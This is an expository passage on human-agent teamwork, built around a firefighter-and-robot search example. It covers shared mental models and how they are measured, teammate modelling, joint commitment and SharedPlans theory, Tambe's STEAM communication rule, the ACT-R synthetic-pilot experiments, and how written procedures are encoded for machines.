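If the agent doesn't play its partners' way, they have to learn its way, sometimes when mistakes are dangerous. Someone playing a computer game can lose a few rounds while working out what an unfamiliar partner is doing, but a relief firefighter who first meets the robot at the door of a burning building can't safely learn by trial and error, and may work with a different robot the following week. Under stress, even people who have learned the new plan may slip back into the old one.

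In the invented example from earlier, the pair saves 2 minutes compared with the procedure when both use the new plan, but loses 6 when the robot uses it and the firefighter slips back to the old procedure. One slip cancels the savings from three good searches, so the new plan saves time on average only if the firefighter slips back less than a quarter of the time. A crew could probably be that reliable if its officers changed the procedure between missions and drilled everyone in it, but not if the robot switched plans on its own in the entrance hall.

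## What must people and agents know in common?

A firefighter and a robot that have agreed on which wing each will search can still misunderstand each other about things the procedure leaves out. The robot might count a room as searched once its camera has swept it, while the firefighter does so only after looking under the beds. The firefighter might also expect the robot to receive every radio call, even though it loses the signal behind concrete walls.

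Psychologists call the knowledge that prevents such misunderstandings a shared mental model. A mental model is an organised understanding of how something works, which a person uses to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Team members share one when they have compatible expectations about the task, the equipment and each other. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) traces the idea to observations of expert teams, which can often coordinate without communicating.

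Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (1993) that a team does best when its members share four mental models. The equipment model covers the tools, such as how far the robot's radio carries. The task model covers procedures, strategies and conditions, such as what counts as a searched room. The team interaction model covers who is responsible for what and who talks to whom, and the team model covers what each member knows, does well and does badly. Later researchers usually merge the four into two, taskwork (equipment and task) and teamwork (team interaction and team).

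Teammates' knowledge has to be compatible, but not identical. The robot has to know that a low-air alarm means its partner will leave within minutes, and the firefighter has to know that the robot can't climb over rubble, but neither has to know how the other's breathing set or motors work. Both also need a rough idea of who knows what, so that each can ask the other. When knowledge is spread across a team and everyone knows where to find it, psychologists call the arrangement transactive memory.

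DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies of human teams and found that transactive memory correlated at 0.44 with team performance, compared with 0.32 for knowledge that members held in common. (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) The gap was wider for teamwork, such as planning and backing each other up, at 0.62 against 0.29. Some of the studies measured transactive memory by asking members to rate their own team, which may have inflated its correlations. Still, these results give no reason for an agent to try to learn everything its partners know.

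### How researchers measure a shared model

Asking people whether they understand each other has limited use, because two people with opposite assumptions may both say yes. A common alternative is to have each person rate how closely pairs of ideas are related, then compare the patterns in their ratings.

Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, measured how similar soldiers' mental models were in 71 newly formed combat teams in the Singapore army. Each soldier read 14 statements about procedures, equipment and tasks, such as "The team is highly effective", and rated how closely related each of the 91 pairs was, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). A program called Pathfinder turned each soldier's ratings into a network, with lines joining closely related statements. The similarity of two soldiers is the number of lines their networks share, divided by the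 number of distinct lines across both networks. For example, if two networks have six lines each and share two, they have ten distinct lines in total and the similarity is 0.2.

That was also the average within the teams, after ten weeks of training together. The three army captains who served as experts agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.71.

Researchers also use questionnaires and concept maps, on which people arrange the team's actions to show who does what and in what order. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared the methods in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010), a separate analysis of 23 studies. The table gives the correlations they found between shared models and two outcomes.

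| Method | Teamwork process | Team performance |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 | 0.39 |

Only the methods that record how pieces of knowledge relate to each other predicted how well people worked together. Each figure comes from only three to nine studies, and the questionnaire results for process varied widely, so the exact ranking means little. But a researcher who finds no link between shared knowledge and teamwork may have used the wrong method to measure that knowledge.

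The same difficulty affects research on people's models of AI. In a proposal for a 2027 workshop, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues list interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests and free drawing among the methods in use. They point out that each method makes different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes the results hard to compare.

### How much does sharing a model help?

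The best-known laboratory study is *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000), in which 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a combat flight simulator on a personal computer. Pairs with more similar mental models, whether of the task or of the team, worked together better and performed better afterwards. Better coordination, cooperation and communication accounted for the whole link between similar models and performance.

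The larger of the two DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus analyses found a correlation of 0.38 between team cognition and performance across more than 3,500 teams. That figure includes transactive memory. For similarity of models alone, the correlation is 0.30, so similarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance between teams. The correlation was 0.37 where somebody rated the team's performance and 0.25 where researchers used an objective measure such as a simulator score, so part of it may come from how raters judge teams.

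These findings are also correlations, and the influence probably runs both ways. People who work well together communicate better and so come to understand the job in the same way.

Results from the field are mixed. Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, studied 306 air traffic controllers and the safety and efficiency records of 47 airports. The two types of shared mental model they measured predicted both safety and efficiency in combination, but neither did so on its own. This may be because controllers already follow detailed procedures, which leave less for shared models to add. Hardly anyone has tested this explanation, but if it is right, it matters a great deal for human-agent teams that follow procedures.

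### Agreeing on something false

A team can share a model that is wrong. If the firefighter and the robot carry the same outdated floor plan, which shows a stairwell as a cupboard, they will divide the search smoothly but leave the stairwell unsearched, and neither will notice anything odd in the other's behaviour.

Lim and Klein therefore measured accuracy separately, by comparing each soldier's network with the average of the three captains' networks. Three weeks later, assessors rated each team on six tasks in the jungle, such as laying an ambush and evacuating casualties. For taskwork, performance had a correlation of 0.29 with similarity within the team and 0.42 with accuracy. For teamwork, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.23.

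Lim and Klein had also expected similarity to help more when the shared model was accurate, but found no sign of this. They suggest that such effects are hard to detect. Members of a very accurate team are also bound to have similar models, since all their models resemble those of the same experts, so a sample contains few teams whose models are very accurate but dissimilar.

An agent that learns from a crew can copy its mistakes, which makes the agent's knowledge more similar to the crew's but no more accurate. Designers need a check from outside the team, such as an instructor's judgement or a fresh inspection of the building.

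### Is the knowledge in people's heads or in what they do together?

Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Interactive team cognition*, argue that team cognition is an activity, not a property or a product, that it is inseparable from its context, and that researchers should measure it at the level of the whole team. They reject the approach taken so far, which treats team knowledge as something that members hold and researchers can add up. When the robot reports a blocked corridor, the firefighter asks about the storeroom beyond it and the two work out another way in, the solution comes from the exchange, so a questionnaire given to each of them beforehand would not have detected it.

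Replacing a team member would help test whether a team's performance depends on shared knowledge or on interaction. Suppose a new firefighter matches the old one on every measure of knowledge. The pair should search as well as before from the first minute if performance depends on shared knowledge, but if it depends on interaction, it should dip and then recover as the two get used to each other.

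Training offers another way to test the shared-knowledge view. *Training adaptive teams* (2010) recommends perturbation training, in which instructors disrupt a team's usual way of coordinating during practice, because teams can apply that experience to situations they have never met. If teams trained this way coped better with a new situation than other teams did, but their members' individual models were no more alike, that would count against the view.

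The existing evidence does not settle the matter. The flight-simulator result is consistent with both views, since knowledge helped only through interaction. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that teamwork behaviour and cohesion explained 11.6% of the differences in performance, and that adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. The increase suggests that shared knowledge is more than a by-product of good interaction, but the measures of behaviour are crude, so the extra 6.8 percentage points may come from interaction that they missed.

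An agent needs both some initial knowledge of its partners and a way to correct that knowledge by talking to them. People make such corrections with small moves such as "You mean the back stairs?", which linguists call grounding. In a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, language models made fewer of these moves than people and seemed to respond as if both sides already understood each other (cited in Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026, *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*).

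### Giving the machine a model of its teammate

A program can model a teammate as a set of explicit entries that it updates and consults. Scheutz and colleagues took this approach to human–robot interaction in 2017, with entries for goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs. The table shows entries a search robot might keep for the firefighter.

| Entry | Content | What the robot can do with it |
|---|---|---|
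| Goal | Find anyone in the left wing before the ladder crew arrives | Judge which news matters to the firefighter |
| Role | Searches the left wing and reports each room | Leave those rooms alone and expect regular reports |
| Capability | Can force doors; has 12 minutes of air left | Ask for help with a locked storeroom while there is still time |
| Belief | The right-hand corridor is open | Compare this with what the robot has seen |

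A "belief" here is just something the program treats as true for the firefighter. Beliefs are the most demanding entries because the robot has to keep two versions of the building, one based on what it has found and one matching what the firefighter presumably pictures. When the robot finds the corridor blocked, it updates its own version at once. It should update the firefighter's version only if the firefighter was in a position to see the blockage or has acknowledged a message about it. With a single version, the robot would plan as if the firefighter automatically knew everything the robot had found.

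With both versions, the robot can also classify the problem it has found. Lindley and colleagues describe a scheme by Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) that separates unsupported beliefs, false beliefs, contradictions between beliefs, and omissions. A firefighter who assumes without evidence that the cellar is empty holds an unsupported belief, and a question from the robot might be enough to deal with it. If the firefighter has never heard that there is a cellar, that is an omission, and the robot needs to tell them about it.

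Lindley and colleagues point out that systems of this sort have mostly worked in controlled settings, with a specific task, a known team and everyone present at the same time. Someone has to decide in advance what the entries can contain. If a robot has no entry for whether its firefighter partner is wearing gloves, it can't use that fact to explain why the partner isn't touching the door handles.

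### Noticing a mismatch from what a partner does

People rarely state their assumptions, so an agent has to infer them. Seo and colleagues (2021) showed in simulated healthcare scenarios that a program can use Bayes' rule to detect when teammates' mental models differ. The program needs a model of the task, a description of how people act under each possible mental model, and a record of what they did.

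Suppose the commander changes the plan and radios an order to leave by the rear stairs instead of the front hall. The robot receives the message, but such calls reach a firefighter inside the building only 80% of the time. So the robot initially assigns a 20% chance that the firefighter missed it. These numbers are invented.

The firefighter now reaches the door to the rear stairs and walks past it. A firefighter who heard the message would do this 10% of the time, and one who missed it would do so 80% of the time. The chance that this firefighter missed the message is now 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 67%. The firefighter then turns towards the front hall. If 60% of those who missed the message and 20% of those who heard it would do that at this point, the chance rises to 86%.

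As with the two fire stations in the previous section, the answer depends on which explanations the robot considers. Suppose one in ten of the firefighters who hear the message have a good reason to carry on, such as hearing a voice further down the corridor, and that these firefighters walk past the door 90% of the time. Walking past the door then raises the chance of a missed message to only 53%, rather than 67%.

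The calculation also can't show who is wrong. It assumed that the robot had the current plan, but the commander may have sent a second message that only the firefighter received. The robot can't tell these two situations apart. It has detected only a lack of similarity between the two models, and it has to ask the firefighter or the commander to find out whose model is accurate.

### Can language models tell what a partner is thinking?

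A language model can read a conversation and guess what each person has in mind, so it doesn't need a fixed list of entries. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to test how well models do this.

Researchers had 25 pairs of people do the Map Task, an exercise from social science. A guide has a map with landmarks and a route, and a follower has a map with only the landmarks. The two communicate by text while the follower tries to draw the route. The researchers interrupted three times to ask what each person was thinking. Afterwards, participants reviewed their own actions one by one, 2,987 in all, and picked labels for how clear the team's goal was, whether their partner had understood, and what they themselves were doing, such as carrying out an agreed plan or repairing a mistake.

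In 13 of the pairs, the guide could see the follower's drawing in progress. People in these pairs reported closer agreement throughout the task than the others did, but their routes were no more accurate, scoring 0.65 on average against 0.67 for pairs whose guide could not see the drawing. With so few pairs, this only suggests that people can feel more aligned without doing the task better.

Chen and colleagues then asked language models to predict a person's next labels from the interaction so far. The table shows the share of predictions that Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Qwen3-4B got right in pairs where the guide could see the drawing. Qwen3-4B is a much smaller model, which the researchers had trained further on part of the dataset.

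| What the model predicted | Claude, follower | Claude, guide | Qwen, follower | Qwen, guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the team's goal | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Whether the partner understood | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| The person's own reasoning | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

The follower figures look better than they are. In the test sessions of this kind, people labeled about 71% of their actions "understood and aligned", so a program that always guessed that label would do nearly as well as Claude in the second row. The models also received the person's labels for earlier actions, which no agent would have on a real job. Stronger models have come out since, though.

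The guides' thinking was much harder to infer. Chen and colleagues suggest that a guide does a lot of planning and monitoring that never appears in the messages. This is a problem for human-autonomy teams because the person directing the work is often the one whose thinking an agent most needs to follow. The participants labelled most of their actions from memory, and the task was a single map exercise with no time limit, so the figures may not apply to a crew under pressure.

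### What people learn about the agent, and how an update can spoil it

People also build models of the agent, and one of the most useful things they learn is where it makes mistakes. Lindley and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2019) as evidence that explanations can help people form better models of a system's behaviour and errors. They add that this learning is often one-sided, because the AI has no model of the person.

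Wrong beliefs about an agent can cause harm even in an office. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who lists sensitive files for version-control software to ignore. If the programmer wrongly assumes that the list also stops a coding agent from reading those files, the data may end up with an outside company.

Accurate knowledge of an agent's errors also goes out of date when the agent changes. Suppose a robot checks 100 rooms for people and gets 80 right. The 20 it gets wrong are all the rooms with large windows, where sunlight interferes with its heat sensor. A firefighter who has learned this rechecks those 20 rooms and trusts the robot on the rest, so the team gets all 100 right.

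The manufacturer then sends an update that raises the robot's score to 90. The robot now handles the sunlit rooms but fails in 10 rooms with heavy furniture, which the old version got right. The firefighter keeps rechecking the sunlit rooms unnecessarily and trusts the robot in the furnished ones. As a result, the team gets 10 more rooms wrong than before the update, even though the robot alone gets 10 more right.

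A designer can measure this risk before release by calculating the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here that share is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. A smaller update that fixed five of the sunlit rooms and broke nothing would score 100%. The robot would then get 85 rooms right, fewer than with the other update, but the team would still get every room right. The larger update is worth having only once the firefighter knows where the new errors are, so a crew should treat an update like a change of procedure and train for it between missions.

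### Shared files whose meaning drifts

Teams that work with language-model agents increasingly write their goals, plans and instructions in files that both people and agents can read. Sharing these files may not be enough to maintain a shared mental model. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who studied three groups in 2026, argue that a file can stay the same while its significance for the work changes.

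The first was a small scientific team that kept a common store of notes, definitions and specifications. Before an analysis, an agent would ask the team structured questions one at a time. One question got three different answers from three people who had presumably thought they agreed. The team settled such differences by talking around the screen, but much of that discussion was never recorded in the files. When someone passed on code that an agent had written, the next person often didn't get the reasons behind it.

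Members of a seven-person machine-learning team believed they shared an objective but understood its priorities or success criteria slightly differently. Often nobody noticed the differences until the next meeting. Members said agents made this worse by producing more work than any one person could keep up with.

The researchers' own group went furthest, giving its agents access to stored goals, specifications and the transcripts of 186 meetings. The agents looked at the goal files first. But people's intentions kept developing in conversation while many of those files were not updated, so an agent could faithfully pursue an outdated goal.

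Lindley and colleagues conclude that a record needs a status as well as content. Readers have to be able to tell whether a goal is current or historical, whether later work has upheld or replaced it, and whether everyone accepts it. Checking all of this constantly would take too much effort, so they suggest checking mainly at what they call consequential moments, when someone is about to act on a record of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Handing over work is one example.

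The evidence for this is thin. Two of the cases are small interview studies, and the third is the researchers' account of their own office, with AI helping to analyse the material. All three groups did desk work with software agents, and nobody has yet tested whether teams that follow the framework do better. A 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which Lindley and colleagues cite, offers some support for the general point. In that study, giving agents context files raised the cost of running them and did not generally improve their success.

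In teams that work by procedures, shared information can go out of date. "East stairs clear" may be true when a rescue crew writes it on the command board at ten past nine and false by half past. An experienced officer looks at the time, thinks about how the fire has spread and asks someone to check. An agent that assumes every entry is still true will send people down the stairs, unless its designers have given each entry a time and an owner and made the agent confirm old entries before acting on them.

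## When should the agent speak, and what should it say?

A robot that tracks what its partner knows can work out that the firefighter has not heard about the blocked corridor. It still has to decide whether to say so. The firefighter may miss a voice behind a door while listening to the robot, but without the report may spend minutes on a plan that can no longer work.

Much of the theory starts from team members' obligations to one another. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by obeying signs, but only the drivers in the convoy act together. Acting together takes extra effort, but it lets members share the work in a way that still works despite certain failures and misunderstandings.

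### The duty to tell before giving up

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, use the convoy to show why good individual intentions are not enough. Driver A leads and driver B follows until B recognises the way home. If A realises that A doesn't know the way after all, the goal is impossible, so A has no reason to keep leading and may speed off, leaving B puzzled. If B recognises a street, the goal is achieved, and B may pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if both drivers are considerate, A may drive on when B stops with engine trouble, assuming that B now knows the way.

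The remedy is a joint commitment. In the form that later systems use, two members are jointly committed to a goal if three things hold:

1. They mutually believe that they have not yet achieved it.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want to achieve it.
3. Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, each can count on the other either to keep pursuing it or, having privately found that it is over, to be trying to make that known.

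Mutual belief means that each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end.

The third condition creates the duty to speak. Suppose the robot finds that the floor of the right wing has collapsed, so it can't finish the search, or hears that everyone who lives in the building is safe outside, so the search has no purpose. It may stop searching, but its new goal is to make sure the firefighter knows. The firefighter should keep searching even if the robot seems to have given up, because the robot must tell the firefighter if the work is futile, and because a team whose members quit on suspicion would soon break up.

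Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that team members can always reach mutual belief, but they can't over an unreliable radio. If the robot reports and the firefighter confirms, the firefighter doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. The robot could confirm the confirmation, but then it wouldn't know whether its own message arrived. A practical team has to stop confirming at some point, usually after one confirmation, and accept the small remaining risk.

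### Helping with an unfinished plan

Joint commitment covers the end of a task well but gives less guidance during the task. Suppose the robot finds a key to a locked storeroom in the firefighter's wing. A good partner would mention the key, but the duty to report the end of the search does not apply, because the search has not been achieved or become impossible or irrelevant.

The theory of SharedPlans (Grosz and Kraus, 1996, *Collaborative plans for complex group action*) separates intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. The robot intends to search the right wing, and it also intends that the firefighter succeed in the left one. The second intention makes the robot consider any action that would help the firefighter, including handing over the key or saying where it is.

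The main example in the work on SharedPlans is a couple, Kate and Dan, who cook dinner together. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs before finding a recipe, and she doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagna. But if both of them need the same pan at the same time, the one who notices should tell the other. A SharedPlan can be partial because the members don't yet know all the steps, who will do them, or whether a new task fits with what they have already promised. They fill these gaps partly by talking.

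The theories differ most over quitting. Grosz and Kraus call the rule in joint intentions "strong and rigid", and their own theory, SharedPlans, lets a member leave without telling the others. Whether the member explains depends on its other intentions, such as wanting the group to work with it again. They point out that some people explain themselves and others don't, and that designers can build agents of either kind. This is a more realistic description of people. But people in a burning building would not want a robot that quits without explaining, so designers should keep the rigid rule for giving up a task and take the duty to help from SharedPlans.

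### STEAM, a teamwork program

Tambe (1997) combined the two theories in roughly this way in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*. His simulated helicopter pilots took part in military training exercises, and in the first version the programmers had written a separate coordination plan for each situation they foresaw. In one run, a scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position.

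Tambe replaced the special plans with STEAM, a set of 283 general rules about teamwork. Its basic unit is the team operator, a plan that belongs to the whole team, such as flying a route or attacking a target. To start one, the leader broadcasts a request and each member confirms in turn. Nobody begins until everyone has confirmed, and the leader repeats the request if the answers don't come in time.

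Each agent keeps its private beliefs about the situation separate from its record of what the team mutually believes. When its private beliefs include a reason to end the team operator and the team's record does not, the agent reports that reason. A pilot agent that sees a tank on the route therefore broadcasts that the flight plan is over and that the next step is to evade a tank, rather than swerving alone. It adds the tank's position and direction because the others need these to evade it. Sharing these details resembles the help in SharedPlans, but the designers have to list in advance which information each step needs.

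STEAM also monitors roles. The designer specifies how each member's work contributes to the whole:

- In an AND combination, the team needs every role. Waiting while scouts look ahead works only if the scouts scout and the others wait.
- In an OR combination, the team can carry on as long as one member does its part.
- In a role dependency, one member can't work without another, as when every helicopter in a formation follows the leader.

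If a failed role makes the team operator impossible, the team starts a repair. Each agent looks for a member that could take over, rules out anyone whose current role is critical, and announces the substitution. The substitute then drops any duties that conflict with its new role. If nobody can take over, the team jointly declares the task a complete failure, so the waiting helicopters would now go home together instead of hovering.

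The same rules have a weakness when applied to the two-wing search, which is an AND combination because the team needs both wings. If the firefighter's low-air alarm sounds and the firefighter leaves, the robot seems the obvious substitute for the left wing, since it could search one wing after the other. A strict reading of the rules excludes the robot because its own wing is also critical. A designer would have to allow roles to be done in turn, or have the robot ask the commander.

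### When is a message worth its cost?

Joint intentions theory requires a team member to try to reach mutual belief but does not specify how. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) contrasts STEAM with a 1995 system by Jennings, in which agents announced success as soon as they believed the goal had been achieved. STEAM's agents first weigh the downsides of speaking against those of staying silent.

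Let τ (tau) be the chance that the team doesn't already know the fact, *C*ₘ the penalty if it doesn't, and *C* the cost of the message. If completing the step is worth *B*, sending the message yields *B* − *C* and silence yields *B* − τ*C*ₘ on average. The agent should therefore speak when

τ × *C*ₘ > *C*.

Suppose the robot finds the east stairway blocked while the firefighter is in the other wing. The numbers are invented. There is a 90% chance that the firefighter doesn't know. A firefighter who doesn't know has a one-in-four chance of trying the stairway and would lose four minutes by doing so, for an average loss of 60 seconds. The expected loss from silence is therefore 0.9 × 60, or 54 seconds. Sending and hearing the message takes the team only 10 seconds, so the robot should report the blockage. It should stay silent only if the chance that the firefighter doesn't know is below one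 in six, for instance when they are both standing in front of the blocked stairway.

The robot may also be unsure whether the stairway is blocked. Suppose smoke hides the stairway and the robot is only 30% sure. A false report would send the firefighter on a detour that wastes 40 seconds. The expected benefit of reporting "blocked" falls to 0.3 × 54, or about 16 seconds, while the expected time lost rises to 10 + 0.7 × 40, or 38 seconds. For such cases, STEAM has a second type of message, which warns of a threat to the plan. "East stairs may be blocked" is less useful than a firm report but doesn't send anyone on a detour. If the warning takes 10 seconds to send and the firefighter loses another 5 allowing for both possibilities, it is just worth sending.

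Tambe compared three versions of the helicopter team. The "balanced" team used the rule, the "cautious" team always communicated, and the "reckless" team sent a message only when the penalty for not sending it was high. With four helicopters in six variants of an attack mission, the balanced and cautious teams always completed the mission, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six helicopters, the cautious team's messages slowed the simulation too much for it to run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even in the normal variant. The balanced team's pilots reported reaching points on their route only when visibility was poor.

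Agents that say little can still succeed when a mission goes as planned. In a different mission, escorting transport helicopters, the reckless team did its job with only one or two messages, but it went wrong when Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late. A crew that judges an agent's reporting only by uneventful missions could easily conclude that the agent needs to say almost nothing.

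These teams contained no people, and the rule needs some changes before it suits teams that do. STEAM estimates the chance that a teammate doesn't know something by assuming that everyone in the same place can sense the same things, but a robot with a heat sensor and a firefighter in smoke can perceive quite different things while standing side by side. The designers also set the costs, and the program treated its values only as low, medium or high. For a person, the cost of a message depends heavily on the moment, since a report that is harmless in a corridor may be dangerous while the firefighter is on a ladder.

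### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the best-known experiments with people, which come from a laboratory in Arizona. A crew of three, communicating only by text, flies a simulated drone and photographs targets. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls the aircraft, and the photographer works the camera. For each target, the navigator should tell the pilot about the next point on the route, the pilot and photographer should agree on speed and altitude, and the photographer should report whether the picture was good. If one message comes late, the aircraft may pass the target before the camera is ready.

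In a preliminary study, twenty crews flew with an ordinary participant as pilot, but in half of them the researchers told the other two members that the pilot was a computer. The two groups of crews performed equally well. Members who had been told that the pilot was a computer rated it more highly as a teammate and sent more suggestions to others (696 against 511). Cooke and colleagues interpret the extra suggestions as a wish to control the machine, although the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. When asked afterwards, 90% of these members said they had suspected that the pilot was human. The question was leading, but the answers still make it hard to know what effect the deception had.

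The main experiment used a real agent that the US Air Force Research Laboratory had built in ACT-R, a framework for computer models of human thinking. The agent could fly and could read and write chat messages. Thirty crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. Ten crews had the agent as pilot, ten had an inexperienced participant, and ten had a member of the research team, who asked scripted questions so that everyone got information in time. The table gives averages. Teams and pilots started each mission with 1,000 points and lost points for mistakes.

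| Measure | ACT-R agent | Inexperienced person | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with the agent did about as well overall as crews of beginners, with no significant difference in team score. But they took longer over each target, and their scores fell over the five missions. The agent stopped responding in four missions, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. The agent could fly, though, and in 120 test runs with simple simulated partners it had scored 889, more than the average human pilot. With people it scored 608, which is another example of the problem with practice partners described earlier.

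Cooke and colleagues trace the difference to how information moved. Members of a good crew "push" information by sending it before anyone asks, but crews with the agent did more "pulling", or asking for it. The agent could say what it needed, but it had little ability to recognize what the others needed or when. Researchers at the same laboratory later described "entrainment", in which one team member's way of communicating gradually changes everyone else's. A pilot that seldom volunteers information may therefore lead its teammates to volunteer less too.

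The counts support this only in part. Crews with the agent sent the fewest status updates, but these totals seem to cover the whole crew, so some of the missing messages may be ones that the pilot never sent. These crews also asked about one another's status less often than the others, about 5.5 times in the first mission against 14.2 in crews of beginners. But unlike the other crews, they didn't improve. They still asked 5.8 times in the fifth mission, while the beginners had roughly halved their questions to 7.4, presumably because people had begun to send the answers in advance.

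The crews that included an experimenter show how much a partner with good timing can help. Their other members were as new to the task as the other crews, yet these crews scored much higher and coped better with surprises such as a new target. Part of this came from better flying, since the experimenters also had the best pilot scores. Still, an agent that asked for and passed on information at the right moment might teach a crew to do the same without a formal lesson.

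A later experiment in the same laboratory added failures and again used a hidden human as the agent. For ten missions, a trained experimenter in another room imitated the ACT-R pilot's limited way of communicating. Over the missions, crews got better at dealing with faulty displays but worse at dealing with failures of the supposed agent. They also pushed more information and pulled less over time, unlike the crews with the real agent. Results like these show how people respond to a partner that behaves in a certain way, but not that a program would behave that way.

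### Movement and standard phrases

An agent can also inform its partner by how it moves, without sending a message. Roboticists call a movement legible if someone watching can quickly tell its goal. A predictable movement is one that an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Suppose the door to the right wing is next to the door to the cellar. The shortest path to the right wing is predictable, but until the last few metres it looks the same as the path to the cellar. If the robot swings out early towards the right wing, it walks a little farther, but the firefighter knows at once where it is going.

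A legible movement lowers the chance that the partner doesn't know, so under Tambe's rule the robot can often leave the message out. This works only if the partner is looking and can see the movement. A movement can also mislead if it already has another meaning. In a convoy, pulling over suggests that the driver no longer needs the leader, so B has to signal when stopping for another reason. Likewise, a robot that pauses in a doorway to recharge a sensor may need to say so if its partners take a pause to mean that it has found someone.

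Silence has the same weakness. Team members can save many messages by reporting only exceptions, but the helicopter company that waited for its dead scout could not tell whether the scout had nothing to report or was unable to report. Regular check-ins solve this and add few messages. If the robot has to report every five minutes, the firefighter can act on a missed report.

Procedures also supply standard phrases, which are short and have one agreed meaning. On aviation radio, "roger" means only that the speaker has received the message, while "wilco" means the speaker will comply. The difference matters for joint commitment because a commander who hears "roger" knows that the order arrived but can't yet count on anyone to carry it out. An agent that uses the two interchangeably will give its partners false assurances, even if its sentences sound natural. *Confirmations and Joint Action*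 (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) similarly explains the many confirmations in task dialogues as a consequence of the partners' joint intention to get the task done.

### When should the agent ask?

The crews in Arizona had to write to the ACT-R pilot in a set format because it could not handle the many ways people phrase things. An agent built on a large language model hardly has this problem. It can phrase a report or a question for almost any situation, including ones that no designer listed. But it may still misjudge when to speak. In the 2024 study described in the previous section, language models checked their understanding less often than people did. Models have changed a great deal since, so a crew should test its own agent for this rather than rely on that result.

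The comparison behind Tambe's rule also applies to clarifying questions. Suppose the commander tells the robot to search "the top floor" of a building that has an attic above its second floor. The robot is 80% sure that the commander means the second floor, and searching the wrong one would waste five minutes. Guessing wastes 0.2 × 300, or 60 seconds, on average. If a question and its answer take 15 seconds, the robot should ask, and it should keep asking such questions until it is at least 95% sure.

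A quicker option is for the robot to state its interpretation and start, for example by saying "Searching the second floor, not the attic." The message takes a few seconds, needs no reply if the interpretation is right, and lets the commander object before the robot has gone far. This suits orders that are easy to reverse, but the robot should wait for an answer before it breaks down a door or leaves its partner alone.

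A question may also be worth more than its calculated value, because it can expose a disagreement among the people, as it did in the scientific team described earlier. But a language model needs very few resources to write a message, while each reader has to spend time on it. The cost term in Tambe's rule covers the whole team, and a designer who counts only the agent's share will build the cautious team, which sends 10 to 20 times as many messages.

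All of this depends on the agent estimating fairly accurately how likely it is to be wrong. If the robot is right about the top floor 80% of the time but rates its confidence at 99%, it will calculate that guessing will lose 3 seconds on average instead of 60, and it will never ask. Better phrasing won't fix that, so the designers have to compare the agent's stated confidence with how often it understands its orders correctly, preferably using orders from the crew it will work with.

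## How can written procedures be put into a form that a machine will follow?

A robot that understands its orders still needs the crew's procedure in a form it can act on. Suppose the search procedure fits on a card:

> The firefighter searches the left wing and the robot searches the right wing. Report each room once you have searched it. If the way is blocked, tell your partner. When the low-air alarm sounds, leave the building.

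A new firefighter could work from this card after a short briefing, and a language-model agent can read it without changes. Somebody has to translate it for other machines, usually into condition-action rules, a plan with blanks to fill in, or a logical formula.

### One card in three forms

Condition-action rules pair a situation with an action. The program keeps checking all the conditions and acts on any rule whose condition holds. The robot's part of the card might become:

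1. If any room in the right wing is unsearched, go to the nearest one.
2. If you are in an unsearched room, search it.
3. If you have just searched a room, report it.
4. If the way is blocked, tell the firefighter.
5. If the low-air alarm sounds, leave the building.

Rules suit work with interruptions, because the robot can react to the alarm whatever it is doing. But people write rules one at a time, and problems arise when the rules combine. If the alarm sounds while a room is still unsearched, rules 1 and 5 send the robot in opposite directions. If the corridor to the nearest room is blocked, the robot reports this, and then rule 1 sends it back to the blockage because that room is still the nearest unsearched one. The rules also leave out the firefighter's part of the work.

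A hierarchical plan breaks a task into smaller tasks. Here the words in italics are blanks, or open parameters, that somebody fills in for each job:

- Search *building* by *time*
  - *First searcher* searches the left wing
  - *Second searcher* searches the right wing
    - For each room: enter, search, report
  - Both meet in the hall

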